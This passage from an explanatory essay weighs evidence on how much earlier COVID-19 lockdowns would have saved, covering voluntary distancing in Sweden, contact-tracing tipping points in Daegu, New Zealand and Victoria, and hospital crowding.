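| 3 weeks | 95% fewer cases | 18 times as many |

All six results fit the delay factor with a steady doubling time of between 4.4 and 5 days.

The larger reductions are not a realistic measure of what the Chinese government could have achieved, though, because they assume a lockdown before anyone had enough evidence to order one. Wuhan's lockdown began on 23 January. Three weeks earlier was 2 January, eight days before China published the virus's genome. Even one week earlier was 16 January, four days before Chinese officials publicly confirmed that the virus was spreading between people.

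The next table compares the four estimates for acting one week sooner. The last column gives the doubling time at which the delay factor alone would produce the same reduction.

| Study | Counted up to | Reduction | Equivalent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock and colleagues, England | 1 July | 47% of deaths | 7.6 days |
| Columbia preprint, United States | 3 May | 54% of deaths | 6.2 days |
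| Lai and colleagues, China | 29 February | 66% of cases | 4.5 days |
| Arnold and colleagues, England | 1 June | 74% of cases | 3.6 days |

The two figures for England are further apart than those for China and the United States. The choice of model and of what to count evidently affects the estimates at least as much as the country does, so these percentages can't be used to rank governments by how much harm their delays caused.

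### Would people have complied a week earlier?

All four studies assume that the same measures would have changed behaviour just as much a week earlier, when far fewer people were ill. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins doubt this for the United States, because people might have complied less readily when they saw less danger. They also note that the Columbia team attributed every change in behaviour to government measures rather than people's own decisions. Arnold and colleagues make the same assumption for England. They consider it reasonable because an epidemic rarely slows on its own while most people are still susceptible. However, frightened people can slow an epidemic by changing their behaviour without being told to.

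Some people acted before the government did. A science writer, whose article *Would an earlier lockdown have halved the death toll* appeared in Prospect in 2020, had taken the children out of school and stopped going out a week before the British lockdown. If many others did the same, news and fear caused part of the slowdown, and an earlier order would not necessarily have brought that part forward. Wood's reconstruction, in which infections were falling before the lockdown, raises the same problem. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), Wood, Wit and colleagues examine cases where they think questionable statistics influenced British policy or public opinion.

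Weaker compliance would reduce the benefit of acting early without removing it. Suppose the advice had come a week sooner but had only half its actual effect until the date people really changed their behaviour, cutting the daily growth factor from 1.21 to 1.135. With everything else happening on its actual date, the rest of the wave would still have been 36% smaller, which is about half the reduction Arnold and colleagues estimated.

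In February 2026, Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson criticised the estimate of 23,000 lives more broadly. They argued that the model depended on untestable assumptions about the virus's early spread, the public's reaction and how hospitals would have coped (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). They also said it mixed the effects of legal restrictions with those of voluntary changes in behaviour, and that it was a scenario exercise, not a peer-reviewed study.

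The critics are right about the public's reaction, and Ferguson's clarification supports their point about mixing two effects. Their complaint about peer review is wrong, since *Science Translational Medicine* published the study in July 2021. The study also differs from the forward-looking scenarios that ministers saw during the pandemic, because the modellers fitted it to what had happened. The early growth rate is uncertain too, but researchers can estimate it from data, whereas nobody can test how people would have responded to an order that the government never gave.

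Huber and Langen (2020), in *The Impact of Response Measures on COVID-19-Related Hospitalization and Death Rates*, compared actual outcomes across regions instead of simulating an alternative history. Germany and Switzerland each imposed their main measures nationwide within a few days, when the epidemic was further along in some regions than in others. In Switzerland, for example, Basel-Stadt passed 1 confirmed infection per 10,000 people on 5 March and St Gallen on 16 March, the day the national closures began. Huber and Langen compared regions at the same number of days after passing that threshold, adjusting for differences such as age, population density and early growth. In both countries, the regions where the measures came later in the local epidemic had higher death rates.

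This is useful support because it comes from real differences between places. It still can't separate the effect of government orders from that of public alarm, because both reached the whole country at about the same time. In regions where the outbreak started early, both therefore came at a later stage of the outbreak.

The benefit may also vary between waves. Kamiya, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating time-dependent contact*, changed the dates of the lockdowns of the pandemic's first year in a model of the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland. Earlier lockdowns substantially reduced later hospital admissions in most cases, but not all.

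### What a smaller first wave does to the second

The estimates for England stop in June or July 2020, so they don't show how many of the people saved in spring would have survived the following winter. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, though the government could have avoided this by also bringing forward its autumn measures.

They estimate that R was about 0.88 during the November lockdown, when schools stayed open, and that the same amount of contact would have produced an R of about 1.05 (95% interval 0.97 to 1.14) without the immunity left by the first wave. Infections would then probably have kept growing. If the first wave had been half as large, R would have been roughly halfway between these two values, at 0.97. With a mean generation interval of 4.9 days, infections would have taken about three months to halve, instead of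 about four weeks.

To keep the full benefit of acting a week earlier in March, the government would therefore have needed stricter or earlier measures in the autumn. The comparison also leaves out the vaccine, which went first to the older people most likely to die.

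## Sweden and the changes people made before orders

Estimates of the effect of acting one week earlier mostly attribute changes in behaviour to government measures. But by mid-March 2020, many people were already avoiding crowds and working from home, before any law required it. If this voluntary distancing had already stopped infections from growing, late lockdown orders account for less of the harm than the delay factor implies. Much of the debate concerns Sweden because it never ordered its population to stay at home.

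### Working backwards from deaths

Nobody could count infections in March 2020, but officials recorded deaths fairly reliably. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, used them to estimate when the people who died had caught the virus. The method rests on one equation:

expected deaths on day t = Σ f(t − d) × π(d)

Here f(t − d) is the number of people infected d days earlier who would eventually die, π(d) is the share of fatal infections that last d days, and the sum runs over all values of d. Wood looked for the curve f that best reproduced the recorded deaths, with a penalty for sudden changes in the growth rate. Some researchers simply moved each death back by a randomly drawn delay, which gives the wrong curve because deaths at the start of an epidemic are mostly among people who died soon after infection.

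By this method, fatal infections were already falling in the UK before the lockdown of 24 March, and in Sweden they most likely peaked only a day or two later than in the UK. Wood also used a simple epidemic model to estimate that R in England was below 1 before the lockdown and fell further after it.

A method that fits smooth curves could blur a sudden drop and date the peak too early. To check this, Wood simulated an epidemic that doubled every 3 days until lockdown and then fell instantly to a fifth of its size. The true peak was one day before lockdown, but the method dated it two to three days before lockdown. Wood then relaxed the smoothness requirement around lockdown until the method dated the simulated peak correctly. With the real English data, the relaxed version dated the peak only one day later than the original version had, still before lockdown.

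The assumed delay from infection to death matters more. In the version Wood and colleagues published later, the average is about 26 days, based on 24,421 hospital deaths in several countries. Ward and Johnsen's estimate for the UK's first wave was just under 20 days, which would move the peak to around the date of the lockdown. Part of the difference may come from patients who caught the virus in hospital and died sooner because they were already frail. When Wood tried to remove these patients from English data, the remaining delays matched the longer estimates. But the death counts also include these patients, which Wood accepts could bias the date of the peak in either direction.

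The REACT-2 survey provides better support. It tested a random sample of people in England for antibodies and asked those who had them when their symptoms began. Subtracting 5.8 days, the average time from infection to symptoms, gives a peak in infections slightly earlier than Wood's, without using data on deaths. However, people were recalling dates from months before, and some of the earliest symptoms they reported were probably from other illnesses.

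Hospital data limit how early infections could have peaked. According to Ferguson, English hospitals diagnosed 2,836 new patients in the week from 16 March and 9,117 in the following week. People entered hospital about nine days after infection on average, so infections in the week ending 20 March were roughly triple those of the week before. Missing reports from some hospitals exaggerate the rise a little, but infections were evidently still growing fast around 16 March, when the government advised everyone to avoid unnecessary contact. Infections could have peaked in the few days before the lockdown, but are very unlikely to have peaked before that advice. The case data that Arnold and colleagues used suggest that growth slowed sharply after the advice but stopped only after the lockdown.

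### A model in which only announcements change R

Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College reached a very different conclusion in *Nature* in 2020. They also started from deaths, in 11 European countries, but they assumed that R stayed constant until a government announced a new measure, then changed in a single step. They assumed that each type of measure had the same proportional effect in every country, except lockdown, whose effect could vary. They estimated that lockdown cut transmission by 81% (75% to 87%) and that all the measures together had prevented 3.1 million deaths by early May. They could not separate the effects of the other measures because governments had introduced them too close together. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state used the study in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

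A model like this has to attribute people's voluntary precautions to whichever announcement came at about the same time. It also favours a few large changes in R over several small ones, so it tends to attribute most of the fall in R to lockdown. Sweden had no lockdown, so the team treated the last Swedish measure as if it were one. When Wood reran the model for England and let R vary smoothly, infections again fell before the lockdown.

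Wood and colleagues make similar objections to other influential models of England, including the one behind the Inquiry's figure of 23,000 deaths. That model lets contact rates change direction only at selected policy dates. It also uses hospital and antibody data, but those data can't correct the timing if the model can't represent a gradual change between announcements.

Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) make another, less convincing criticism in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, a commentary on the Imperial paper of the same name. They object that R falls anyway as people become immune. By the end of the first wave, 5 to 10% of people in Britain were immune, which would lower R by the same proportion if everyone were equally likely to catch the virus. Wood and colleagues point out that immunity has a larger effect when the most sociable and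 susceptible people catch the virus first. With the variation they cite for England and Scotland, immunity would have lowered R by 14 to 26%. R had to fall by about two-thirds to get from 3 to 1, so most of the fall must have come from changes in behaviour.

In a later comparison of the UK, Sweden and Denmark, the Imperial team dropped the disputed assumption and estimated R from deaths without assuming which measures had worked. Ferguson says nobody will ever know whether a more voluntary approach could have brought R below 1 in the UK. He also says people would have had to cut their contacts by about the same amount either way.

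### What lockdowns added

Wood and colleagues applied the reconstruction to ten countries in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*. Infections started falling at the time of lockdown only in Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second. In the other waves they peaked earlier, or fell without a full lockdown. In most countries R was close to 1 when the first lockdown began, and it was clearly below 1 only in England, Italy and the Netherlands.

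The usual evidence for lockdowns is also weaker than it looks. Governments treated lockdown as a last resort, so they imposed it while reported cases and deaths were still rising. Because both figures lag infections, they would have peaked after the lockdown even if an earlier measure had already worked. This is a good reply to Bradde and colleagues' finding that deaths peaked about 20 days after lockdown across Europe.

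Wood and colleagues accept that lockdowns made infections fall faster. *Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of 'Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'* (Oliver Johnson, 2025) shows how much that could matter even if R was already below 1. During England's lockdown in early 2021, deaths fell by 28% a week, and 33,773 people died in the 100 days after the peak. If deaths had fallen by only 10% a week, about 65,100 would have. The 10% is an illustration, since nobody knows how fast deaths would have fallen without a lockdown. Johnson also notes that 32,052 of the 33,773 deaths came in the first 60 days, so the benefit of continuing a lockdown shrinks while its costs keep growing.

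The same reasoning applies to a late lockdown. Suppose voluntary distancing was already halving infections every 28 days, and a lockdown would halve them every 10 days. Waiting another week would raise the number of infections still to come by 29%. If infections were doubling every 4 days before the lockdown, the same wait would make that number 4.3 times as large. So if Wood is right about the peak, the last few days of delay before the British lockdown did some harm, but far less than a week of unchecked growth.

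### Shops, bank cards and borders

Mobile phone records give more direct evidence of voluntary distancing. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used them to track visits to 2.25 million American businesses in spring 2020. They compared businesses in the same commuting area but on opposite sides of a state or county border, where only one side had a stay-at-home order. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and legal orders explained only 7 of those points. People started staying away before the orders, stayed away more when their county reported more deaths, and switched from busy shops to quieter ones.

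The border comparison misses any effect an order had on people outside its area. If an order in Illinois also alarmed shoppers in Iowa, visits would have fallen on both sides and the order would seem less effective than it was. Counting visits to businesses also leaves out schools, offices and private homes. Still, a gap of this size is hard to explain unless most of the change was voluntary.

Adam Sheridan and colleagues found much the same in Scandinavia, using customer accounts at a large bank. Spending fell by about 25% in Sweden and 29% in Denmark, where the government had ordered far more closures. Young people cut their spending more in Denmark, while older people cut theirs more in Sweden. This suggests that laws mainly changed the behaviour of people who were at low risk from the virus but could still pass it on.

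When R is close to 1, a small difference in behaviour can greatly change the number of deaths. If R starts at 2.8, cutting transmission by 68% brings it to 0.9, and infections then halve about once a month. Cutting transmission by 75% brings R to 0.7, so infections halve every nine or ten days and there are about a third as many after the peak. The extra 7 percentage points happen to match Goolsbee and Syverson's estimate of how much legal orders reduced shop visits. Shop visits are not the same as transmission, but the example shows why a law that hardly changes total activity might still prevent many deaths.

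### Sweden, Denmark and the UK

Sweden left many decisions to individuals, but it also issued rules and advice. It banned gatherings of more than 500 people from 12 March and more than 50 from 29 March. On 16 March the Public Health Agency asked people over 70 to limit their contacts and people in Stockholm to work from home if they could. Upper secondary schools and universities moved online on 18 March, but schools for younger children, shops and restaurants stayed open.

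Denmark announced much stricter measures on 11 March, before it had reported any deaths. It soon closed all schools, many businesses and its borders, and banned gatherings of more than ten people. Denmark never ordered its population to stay at home, though people often call its measures a lockdown. Comparing it with Sweden therefore shows the effect of early mandatory closures, but doesn't show much about stay-at-home orders.

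According to Ferguson, Swedes reduced their visits to workplaces and public spaces almost as much as Danes did, but R took longer to fall below 1 in Sweden than in Denmark or the UK, and it fell less overall. Wood estimates that fatal infections in Sweden peaked only a day or two after the UK's, which conflicts with Ferguson's claim about timing. They agree more about what came next, as Wood and colleagues' reconstruction shows that the Swedish wave was broader than those in countries that locked down, with several smaller peaks.

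The death tolls were further apart than the changes in behaviour. Denmark's first wave killed about 104 people per million. Sweden's killed fewer than 6,000 people, or somewhat under 600 per million, and England's killed roughly 860 per million by Knock and colleagues' estimate. Several studies have tried to work out how much of the gap between countries came from their policies:

| Study | Change in policy | Estimated effect in the first wave |
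|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Sweden follows the UK or Denmark | Swedish deaths more than halve |
| Mishra and colleagues | The UK follows Sweden | UK deaths roughly double |
| Born and colleagues | Sweden locks down for nine weeks | 75% fewer infections, 38% fewer deaths |
| *The effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the demand for health care* | Denmark follows Sweden | Danish deaths rise from 104 to 522 per million |

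*Comparing the responses of the UK, Sweden and Denmark to COVID-19* (Mishra, Scott and colleagues, 2021) modelled each country's epidemic using the changes in R estimated for another. Those changes include the effects of both voluntary distancing and laws, so the results can't show what a legal order alone would have done.

Born, Dietrich and Müller (2021), in *The lockdown effect*, compared Sweden with a weighted average of other European countries whose early epidemics resembled Sweden's. The difference took three to four weeks to appear. An earlier version, from May 2020, had found no systematic difference, probably because it was too soon to see one. They also estimated that a lockdown would have reduced Sweden's economic output only a little further, which makes sense if Swedes had already reduced their activity voluntarily.

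*The effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the demand for health care* uses Sweden's epidemic to predict what would have happened in Denmark and Norway. The prediction is reliable only if the three countries were otherwise alike. Many Stockholm families spent the last week of February on skiing holidays in the Alps, and they may have brought home more infections than travellers brought to Denmark or Norway. That bad luck probably accounts for some of the gap in deaths.

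Sweden's first wave also provided a test of the models that had alarmed other governments. In March 2020 Ferguson's team projected about 35,000 first-wave deaths in Sweden if the whole population practised social distancing, the scenario that Wood and colleagues consider closest to what the country did. The projection was about six times the actual number. Ferguson rejects the comparison because the scenario was for mitigation and Sweden achieved suppression. His objection has some merit, but the model left out voluntary distancing, so ministers could not have used it to predict that advice and a few bans would be enough.

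Brazil also had no national lockdown, though some states imposed comparable measures. Ferguson says Brazil did not bring R below 1 until the autumn of 2020, and that accumulated immunity probably contributed to the fall. Swedes could follow official advice more easily than many Brazilians because many Swedes lived alone, could work from home and had paid sick leave.

### The Swedish commission and the later death toll

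The Swedish government appointed a commission in June 2020 to examine its response. In its final report in February 2022, the commission concluded that relying mainly on advice and voluntary compliance had been "fundamentally correct". But it found that the early measures were too few and too late. It thought Sweden should have taken more intrusive measures in February and March 2020, including temporarily closing some indoor public places and asking people returning from badly affected areas to quarantine at home. In an earlier report on elderly care, it had named the general spread of the virus as probably the most important reason for the many deaths in care homes.

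The commission therefore defended voluntary measures but criticised the delay, and the arithmetic supports separating the two. If infections were doubling every 4 days and Swedes had changed their behaviour a week earlier, the first wave would have been about 70% smaller, even without a stay-at-home order. As in England, deaths might have fallen by less because of care homes.

Over the whole pandemic, Sweden did much better than its first wave suggested. The World Health Organization estimated its excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 at 56 per 100,000 people a year, compared with 109 in the UK, 32 in Denmark and about zero in Norway. Sweden's deaths from 2020 to 2022 were only about 4% above the average for the three years before the pandemic, one of the smallest excesses in Europe. Norway and Finland had most of their excess deaths in 2022, after nearly all their older people had been vaccinated.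 The ranking also depends on the baseline, because a simple average ignores ageing and the long-term fall in death rates.

These figures are strong evidence that a country could avoid disaster without locking down, but much weaker evidence that Sweden was right to wait in March 2020. Sweden later tightened its rules, limiting public gatherings to eight people in November 2020 and passing a law in January 2021 that let it close businesses. A low total over three years also doesn't mean the deaths in the first wave were unavoidable.

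### What Herby, Jonung and Hanke measured

The best-known case against lockdowns is a meta-analysis by the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke, which combines the results of earlier studies. In January 2022 they concluded that lockdowns in Europe and the United States reduced COVID-19 deaths in spring 2020 by 0.2%. In a 2023 book they raised the estimate to 3.2%, or 10.7% when they added up separate estimates for individual measures.

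They defined a lockdown as at least one compulsory NPI, so even a mask mandate could count. Ferguson objected that by this definition the UK had been in lockdown almost continuously since March 2020. However, their main estimate compares the average set of restrictions with a policy of recommendations alone, which is reasonable for measuring what compulsion adds. Any benefit from advice or voluntary precautions is present on both sides of that comparison, so the estimate doesn't include it.

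Critics also objected to the choice of studies. Herby and colleagues left out epidemic models because their assumptions often include the effect they are supposed to measure. The dispute over Flaxman's model shows that this concern is fair, but the statistical studies they kept are also biased, because governments tend to tighten restrictions when they expect more deaths, which can make restrictions look useless. In the first version, one study by Carolyn Chisadza and colleagues had most of the weight in the 0.2% estimate, and Chisadza publicly disagreed with how Herby and colleagues had used it.

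They excluded studies comparing early lockdowns with late ones, which is their most important omission for judging the effect of delay. They argued that governments could hardly have known the right moment, and that politicians and the public react to the same news, so researchers can't separate the effect of an early order from that of early public alarm. Both points are reasonable, but the exclusion means that their estimate is an average for restrictions as governments actually imposed them, often after people had already changed their behaviour. That average could be small even if acting a week or two sooner would have had a large benefit.

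### Late orders and late behaviour

Voluntary distancing reduces the benefit of an earlier legal order, because the order has less left to change, but not the benefit of distancing earlier. If people would have cut their contacts on 16 March anyway, persuading them to do so on 9 March still removes a week of growth.

People also tend to react late when left to themselves. Goolsbee and Syverson found that Americans responded to local deaths, which reflect infections from about three weeks earlier. Governments often knew more than the public, and some used their authority to reassure people. In the first week of March 2020, Macron went to the theatre and de Blasio told New Yorkers to go on with their lives. They were delaying voluntary distancing as well as legal restrictions. Honest warnings and wider testing would have given people a reason to be careful sooner, and would have cost far less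 than a lockdown.

Warnings might have had less effect while few people had died, and the Scandinavian spending data suggest that people who felt safe had less reason to follow them. Denmark shows that people will sometimes cooperate before they see deaths, but its government used legal closures as well as advice. Danes could also see from the closures how seriously their government took the threat, so even good data on people's movements can't fully separate an order's legal force from its effect as a warning.

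## South Korea, New Zealand and Victoria: limits beyond which control gets harder

Voluntary distancing can make a delay less harmful than the delay factor implies, but limited capacity can make it more harmful. The formula assumes that measures work equally well on large and small outbreaks. This is roughly true of school closures, but contact tracers can follow up only so many cases a day, and hospitals have limited beds and nurses. Once an outbreak exceeds those limits, each infection leads to more infections or more deaths than before.

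### What tracing can do with a small outbreak

Contact tracers interview people who test positive, list those they may have infected and ask them to quarantine. *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*, published by Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues on 28 February 2020, simulated how well this might work. Each simulated outbreak began with 5, 20 or 40 cases, and each case could infect a random number of others until isolated. The team ran every combination of assumptions 1,000 times. An outbreak counted as controlled if it stayed below 5,000 cases and had no new infections between weeks 12 and 16.

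In the main scenario, R was 2.5, there were 20 initial cases and 15% of transmission happened before symptoms. Tracing 80% of contacts controlled 89% of these simulated outbreaks, but only 31% when the average time from symptoms to isolation rose from 3.8 days to 9.1. If one infection in ten caused no symptoms, it controlled 37%. In Vo', about four in ten infections caused no symptoms. The model assumed that contacts were isolated only once they fell ill, which made control look harder, and that isolation always worked, which made it look easier.

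The number of initial cases also made a large difference. With five initial cases, more than 40% of outbreaks ended without any tracing, because many infected people happened to infect nobody or isolated in time. Each chain of infection in the model is independent, so an outbreak with 40 initial cases is like eight separate outbreaks of five, and it ends only if all eight do. If each has a 40% chance of ending, the chance that all eight end is 0.4^8, or less than one in a thousand. An outbreak that doubles every 4 days grows from 5 cases to 40 in 12 days.

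Hellewell and colleagues set no limit on how many people the tracers could follow. They reported that many of the controlled outbreaks peaked at between 25 and 100 symptomatic cases a week. At 20 contacts per case, tracers would have to find 2,000 people in a week with 100 cases. According to SAGE's minutes of 18 February, England could handle five cases a week and could perhaps reach 50. The UK's confirmed total rose by 143 in the week to 6 March, and officials ended community testing a week later.

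### How an overload feeds itself

Suppose a region's tracers can handle 100 new cases a day. People whose cases they handle infect 0.8 others on average, and people they miss infect 1.4. (Some distancing is already in place, or the second number would be higher.)

1. Up to 100 cases a day, the tracers reach everyone. R is 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks.
2. At a higher number, N, they reach only 100 of the N cases, so R = 1.4 − 0.6 × 100/N.
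3. At 150 cases a day they reach two-thirds of them, and R is exactly 1.
4. Above 150, cases grow. The tracers then reach a smaller share, R rises further and cases grow faster.

The table shows two outbreaks, one just below the tipping point and one just above it, each with a new generation of infections every 5 days.

| Day | New cases a day, starting at 140 | New cases a day, starting at 160 |
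|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 160 |
| 10 | 130 | 170 |
| 20 | 112 | 188 |
| 30 | 77 | 225 |
| 60 | 20 | 717 |

If infections were doubling every 4 days before tracing began, they would rise from 140 a day to 160 in about 18 hours. Based on the delay factor alone, waiting those 18 hours would make the outbreak 14% larger, but after 60 days it is about 35 times larger than it would have been without the wait. On day 0, tracers could have reversed the larger outbreak with capacity for 107 cases a day, but by day 60 they would need capacity for 478. Alternatively, restrictions that halve infections every 14 days would bring the outbreak back to the tipping point in about a month.

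A fuller model with parameters from Germany behaves the same way. In *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2020) modelled infected people the authorities had found separately from those still hidden. If tracers reached two-thirds of contacts within a day, testing and tracing could contain the virus as long as each hidden case infected no more than about 1.9 others (95% interval 1.42 to 2.70). With testing alone, the limit was 1.4. Without precautions, each hidden case would have infected about 3.3 others, so even good tracing had to be combined with some distancing.

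The team then added 4,000 hidden infections, most of them within a week, to represent Germans returning from summer holidays. Tracers contained the surge if they could handle 718 detected cases a day, but lost control if they could handle only 470. In another simulation, people became slightly less careful, so each hidden case infected an average of 2.0 others instead of 1.8. Cases rose slowly for about 100 days until they exceeded the tracers' capacity, and then rose steeply even though people's behaviour had not changed again.

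Both calculations use a fixed cap, but real tracers can work longer hours or concentrate on the riskiest contacts, so they probably lose control more gradually. The evidence from real outbreaks is also weak. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a systematic review, covers 18 modelling studies and 14 observational studies, and the observational studies gave only very low-certainty evidence that tracing helped. Tracers almost certainly have a limit, but it is hard to predict where it is.

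### Daegu, February 2020

South Korea confirmed its first case on 20 January, the same day as the United States. A week later health officials asked private companies to develop tests, and they authorised the first on 4 February. Laboratories across the country were soon using it. By 17 February the country had 30 confirmed cases, and tracers had followed up their contacts.

The next day a 61-year-old woman tested positive in Daegu, a city of 2.4 million people. She had attended crowded services at a branch of the Shincheonji Church of Jesus, where the virus was already spreading unnoticed. By 29 February South Korea had more than 3,000 cases. It reported 909 new cases that day, over 700 of them in Daegu.

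Tracers could not interview people at that rate, but most of the early patients belonged to the same church. The authorities obtained its membership lists and tested members without first working out who had met whom. Drive-through sites sped up testing, and medical staff came from other regions. The city asked residents to stay at home but did not order them to, and most complied. By mid-March the whole country was reporting about 100 new cases a day.

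### New Zealand, March 2020

New Zealand found its first case on 28 February. It told almost everyone arriving from abroad to isolate from 16 March and closed the border to most foreigners on 19 March. On 23 March, when the country had 102 cases and no deaths, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced a strict lockdown with two days' notice, as Science Media Centre's *Two years since NZ first locked down* (2022) recounts. Johnson announced the British lockdown on the same date, when the UK had 335 deaths.

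New Zealand soon committed to elimination, which means ending local transmission and keeping the virus out. New cases peaked at 89 a day, and the strictest rules lasted 33 days. By 8 June, 22 people had died and the country had no known active cases. Life in the country was then close to normal until a new cluster appeared in Auckland in August.

New Zealand's government had acted early partly because its other defences were weak. The Royal Commission that later reviewed the response said in its first report, as quoted by the NZ Herald, that contact tracing and other available tools initially limited the government's options. The commission thought the country would have relied less on lockdowns if it had been better prepared. A country with few tracers reaches its tipping point sooner, so it has to act earlier.

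### Victoria, June to October 2020

The Australian state of Victoria had also nearly eliminated the virus by May 2020, and was quarantining returning travellers in hotels. Genomic testing showed that the second wave almost certainly came from two of those hotels, according to a World Socialist Web Site article on the state's hotel quarantine inquiry (Scott, 2020). More than 18,000 people caught the virus and 801 died.

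Victoria reported 25 new cases on 20 June and 191 on 7 July. The Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the Victorian Government’s COVID–19 contact tracing system and testing regime* (2020), conducted by a committee of the state's upper house, recommended that a tracing system should be able to manage 4 new cases a day per million people, with an extreme stress test at 40. For Victoria's 6.7 million people, that is about 27 and 270 cases a day. The state passed 27 in the last week of June and 270 around 10 July, and daily cases peaked at about 700.

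At the start of the pandemic, Victoria's contact tracers entered information by hand, which the committee blamed for significant errors. During the second wave, some cases were lost and others duplicated. Alan Finkel, Australia's chief scientist, told the committee that a system designed for measles and other less common infections was easy to overwhelm when cases doubled every four or five days.

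Laboratory delays made the overload worse. One doctor said the wait for results grew from two or three days to seven or eight during the state's intensive testing campaigns. Finkel thought even responsible people would struggle to isolate for several days without a result. Another doctor's patient waited six days after the test for tracers to call. The mean generation interval is about five days, so by then many of the people that patient had infected could have infected others. The Parliament of Victoria committee noted that a company had offered the state tracing software in March, but the state did not start introducing a digital system until the end of August.

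The state government locked down ten postcodes from 1 July and the whole of Melbourne from 8 July, then added a curfew and stricter rules on 2 August. Melbourne's lockdown lasted 111 days. Tim Read, a member of the state parliament, told the committee that decision-makers had relied too much on contact tracers in June and July, when the epidemic was already too large for them. Neighbouring New South Wales had outbreaks seeded from Melbourne that July and kept them to around 20 cases a day without a lockdown. But it started with fewer cases, and Victoria's epidemic also lasted longer because the virus had entered aged care homes and workplaces whose staff couldn't easily stay at home.

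| Outbreak | Peak new cases a day | Peak per million people | Stay-at-home order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daegu | over 700 | about 300 | none |
| New Zealand | 89 | about 18 | 33 days |
| Victoria | about 700 | about 105 | 111 days in Melbourne |

Relative to population, Daegu's outbreak peaked nearly three times as high as Victoria's, yet South Korea controlled it faster and without a lockdown. The tipping point therefore depends on how quickly laboratories return results, how many staff can come from elsewhere and whether the infected people belong to a group that officials can identify, rather than on a fixed number of cases. Contreras and colleagues note that after cases pass the tipping point, a circuit breaker, a short lockdown with a planned end, can bring them back within the tracers' capacity. Victoria's lockdown eventually did so, and the state had no known local cases by late November.

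### When hospitals fill up

Hospital capacity is another limit. In early March about 2,000 Daegu patients were waiting at home for a bed, and some died while waiting. In response, the government moved people with mild illness into dormitories and training centres.

A very crowded hospital may also give worse care to the patients it admits. Kadri, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Association between caseload surge and COVID-19 survival in 558 U.S. hospitals*, followed 144,116 adults admitted with COVID-19 between March and August 2020. For each hospital in each month, they calculated a surge index, which is the number of COVID-19 patients, weighted by severity, relative to the hospital's beds before the pandemic. They then compared the risk-adjusted odds of dying in hospital or being discharged to a hospice:

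| Surge index, by percentile | Odds of death compared with the lower half (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 50th to 75th | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.23) |
| 75th to 90th | 1.24 (1.12 to 1.38) |
| 90th to 95th | 1.42 (1.27 to 1.60) |
| 95th to 99th | 1.59 (1.41 to 1.80) |
| Above 99th | 2.00 (1.69 to 2.38) |

They estimated that crowding may have contributed to 5,868 (3,584 to 8,171) of the 25,344 deaths, or 23%. The odds of death rose steadily with crowding, so there does not seem to be a single threshold above which deaths jump. Crowding could still make a delay much deadlier. Suppose 10% of patients die in a hospital with spare capacity, and a week's delay multiplies admissions by 3.4. If the extra admissions made every patient's hospital as crowded as the top 1%, about 18% would die, and deaths would rise about 6-fold. Few regions would see a change that extreme, but the estimate also leaves out people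 who never got a bed.

The main weakness of the study is that patients in crowded hospitals may have been sicker in ways the data did not record. The mix of patients also changed, with the Hispanic share of COVID-19 patients in the most crowded category rising from 18% in spring to 65% in summer, according to CIDRAP's *COVID-19 surges at US hospitals may have led to 6,000 deaths*. *Seasonal COVID-19 surge related hospital volumes and case fatality rates*, a study of more than 7,000 patients, reports that people seemed more severely ill at their first visit during a winter surge. Sicker patients would make crowded wards look more harmful than they were. But if people came late because they knew the hospitals were full, the surge partly caused their severity.

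Studies of other patients had mixed results. *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions* reports that death rates for five other conditions in Ontario and Alberta did not change as hospitals filled with COVID-19 patients, though COVID-19 patients were more likely to die. Hospitals may have protected other patients by postponing routine work, or the COVID-19 patients may have been sicker. In the United States, *Association Between the COVID-19 Pandemic and Insurance-Based Disparities in Mortality* reports that the odds of death after major surgery rose 38% more in hospitals with very high COVID-19 burdens than in those with low ones. The risk increased for urgent and emergency operations, but not clearly for planned ones.

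*One in five COVID-19 deaths during delta wave* (ACP Hospitalist, 2024) describes a follow-up study of 223,380 patients at 620 American hospitals during the Delta wave of 2021. Crowding was again associated with higher mortality, even in large hospitals with several intensive care units, and the researchers linked it to about one death in five. Because the pattern recurred in 2021, the inexperience of early 2020 is less likely to explain it. But the follow-up used the same kind of index, so it doesn't rule out differences in how sick the patients were as an explanation.

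More than half the patients in Kadri and colleagues' study were in the most crowded tenth of hospital-months, so there was often room elsewhere. In an editorial on the study, Vineet Chopra of the University of Michigan criticised a system of "every hospital for itself" and called for regional coordination. Moving patients early would let a region treat more people well, but it would help less once all its hospitals were full.

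### Islands, experience and luck

New Zealand is a remote island country, and South Korea's only land border is closed to ordinary travel. This made it easier to limit infections arriving from abroad, which can give contact tracers more cases than they can handle. But the UK is also on islands, and Victoria lost control while Australia's borders were closed. Rachelle Binny and colleagues modelled New Zealand's first wave and found that the timing of the lockdown affected the outcome far more than that of the border measures. Border measures alone would not have controlled the outbreak, because the virus was already in the country.

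Samoa, Tonga and Tokelau, by contrast, closed their borders before that happened and needed no lockdown, according to the Royal Commission's first report. Countries with busy land borders and many commuters could hardly have done the same, and most did not yet know how dangerous the virus was.

South Korea had a more specific advantage in its experience of MERS, another coronavirus disease, which infected 186 people there in 2015 and killed 38. Parliament then created a fast route for authorising tests and gave contact tracers access to phone locations and bank card records during outbreaks. Other countries could have prepared in similar ways, though many voters would have objected to the surveillance. New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS or MERS, so experience explains how South Korea avoided a lockdown better than it explains New Zealand's success.

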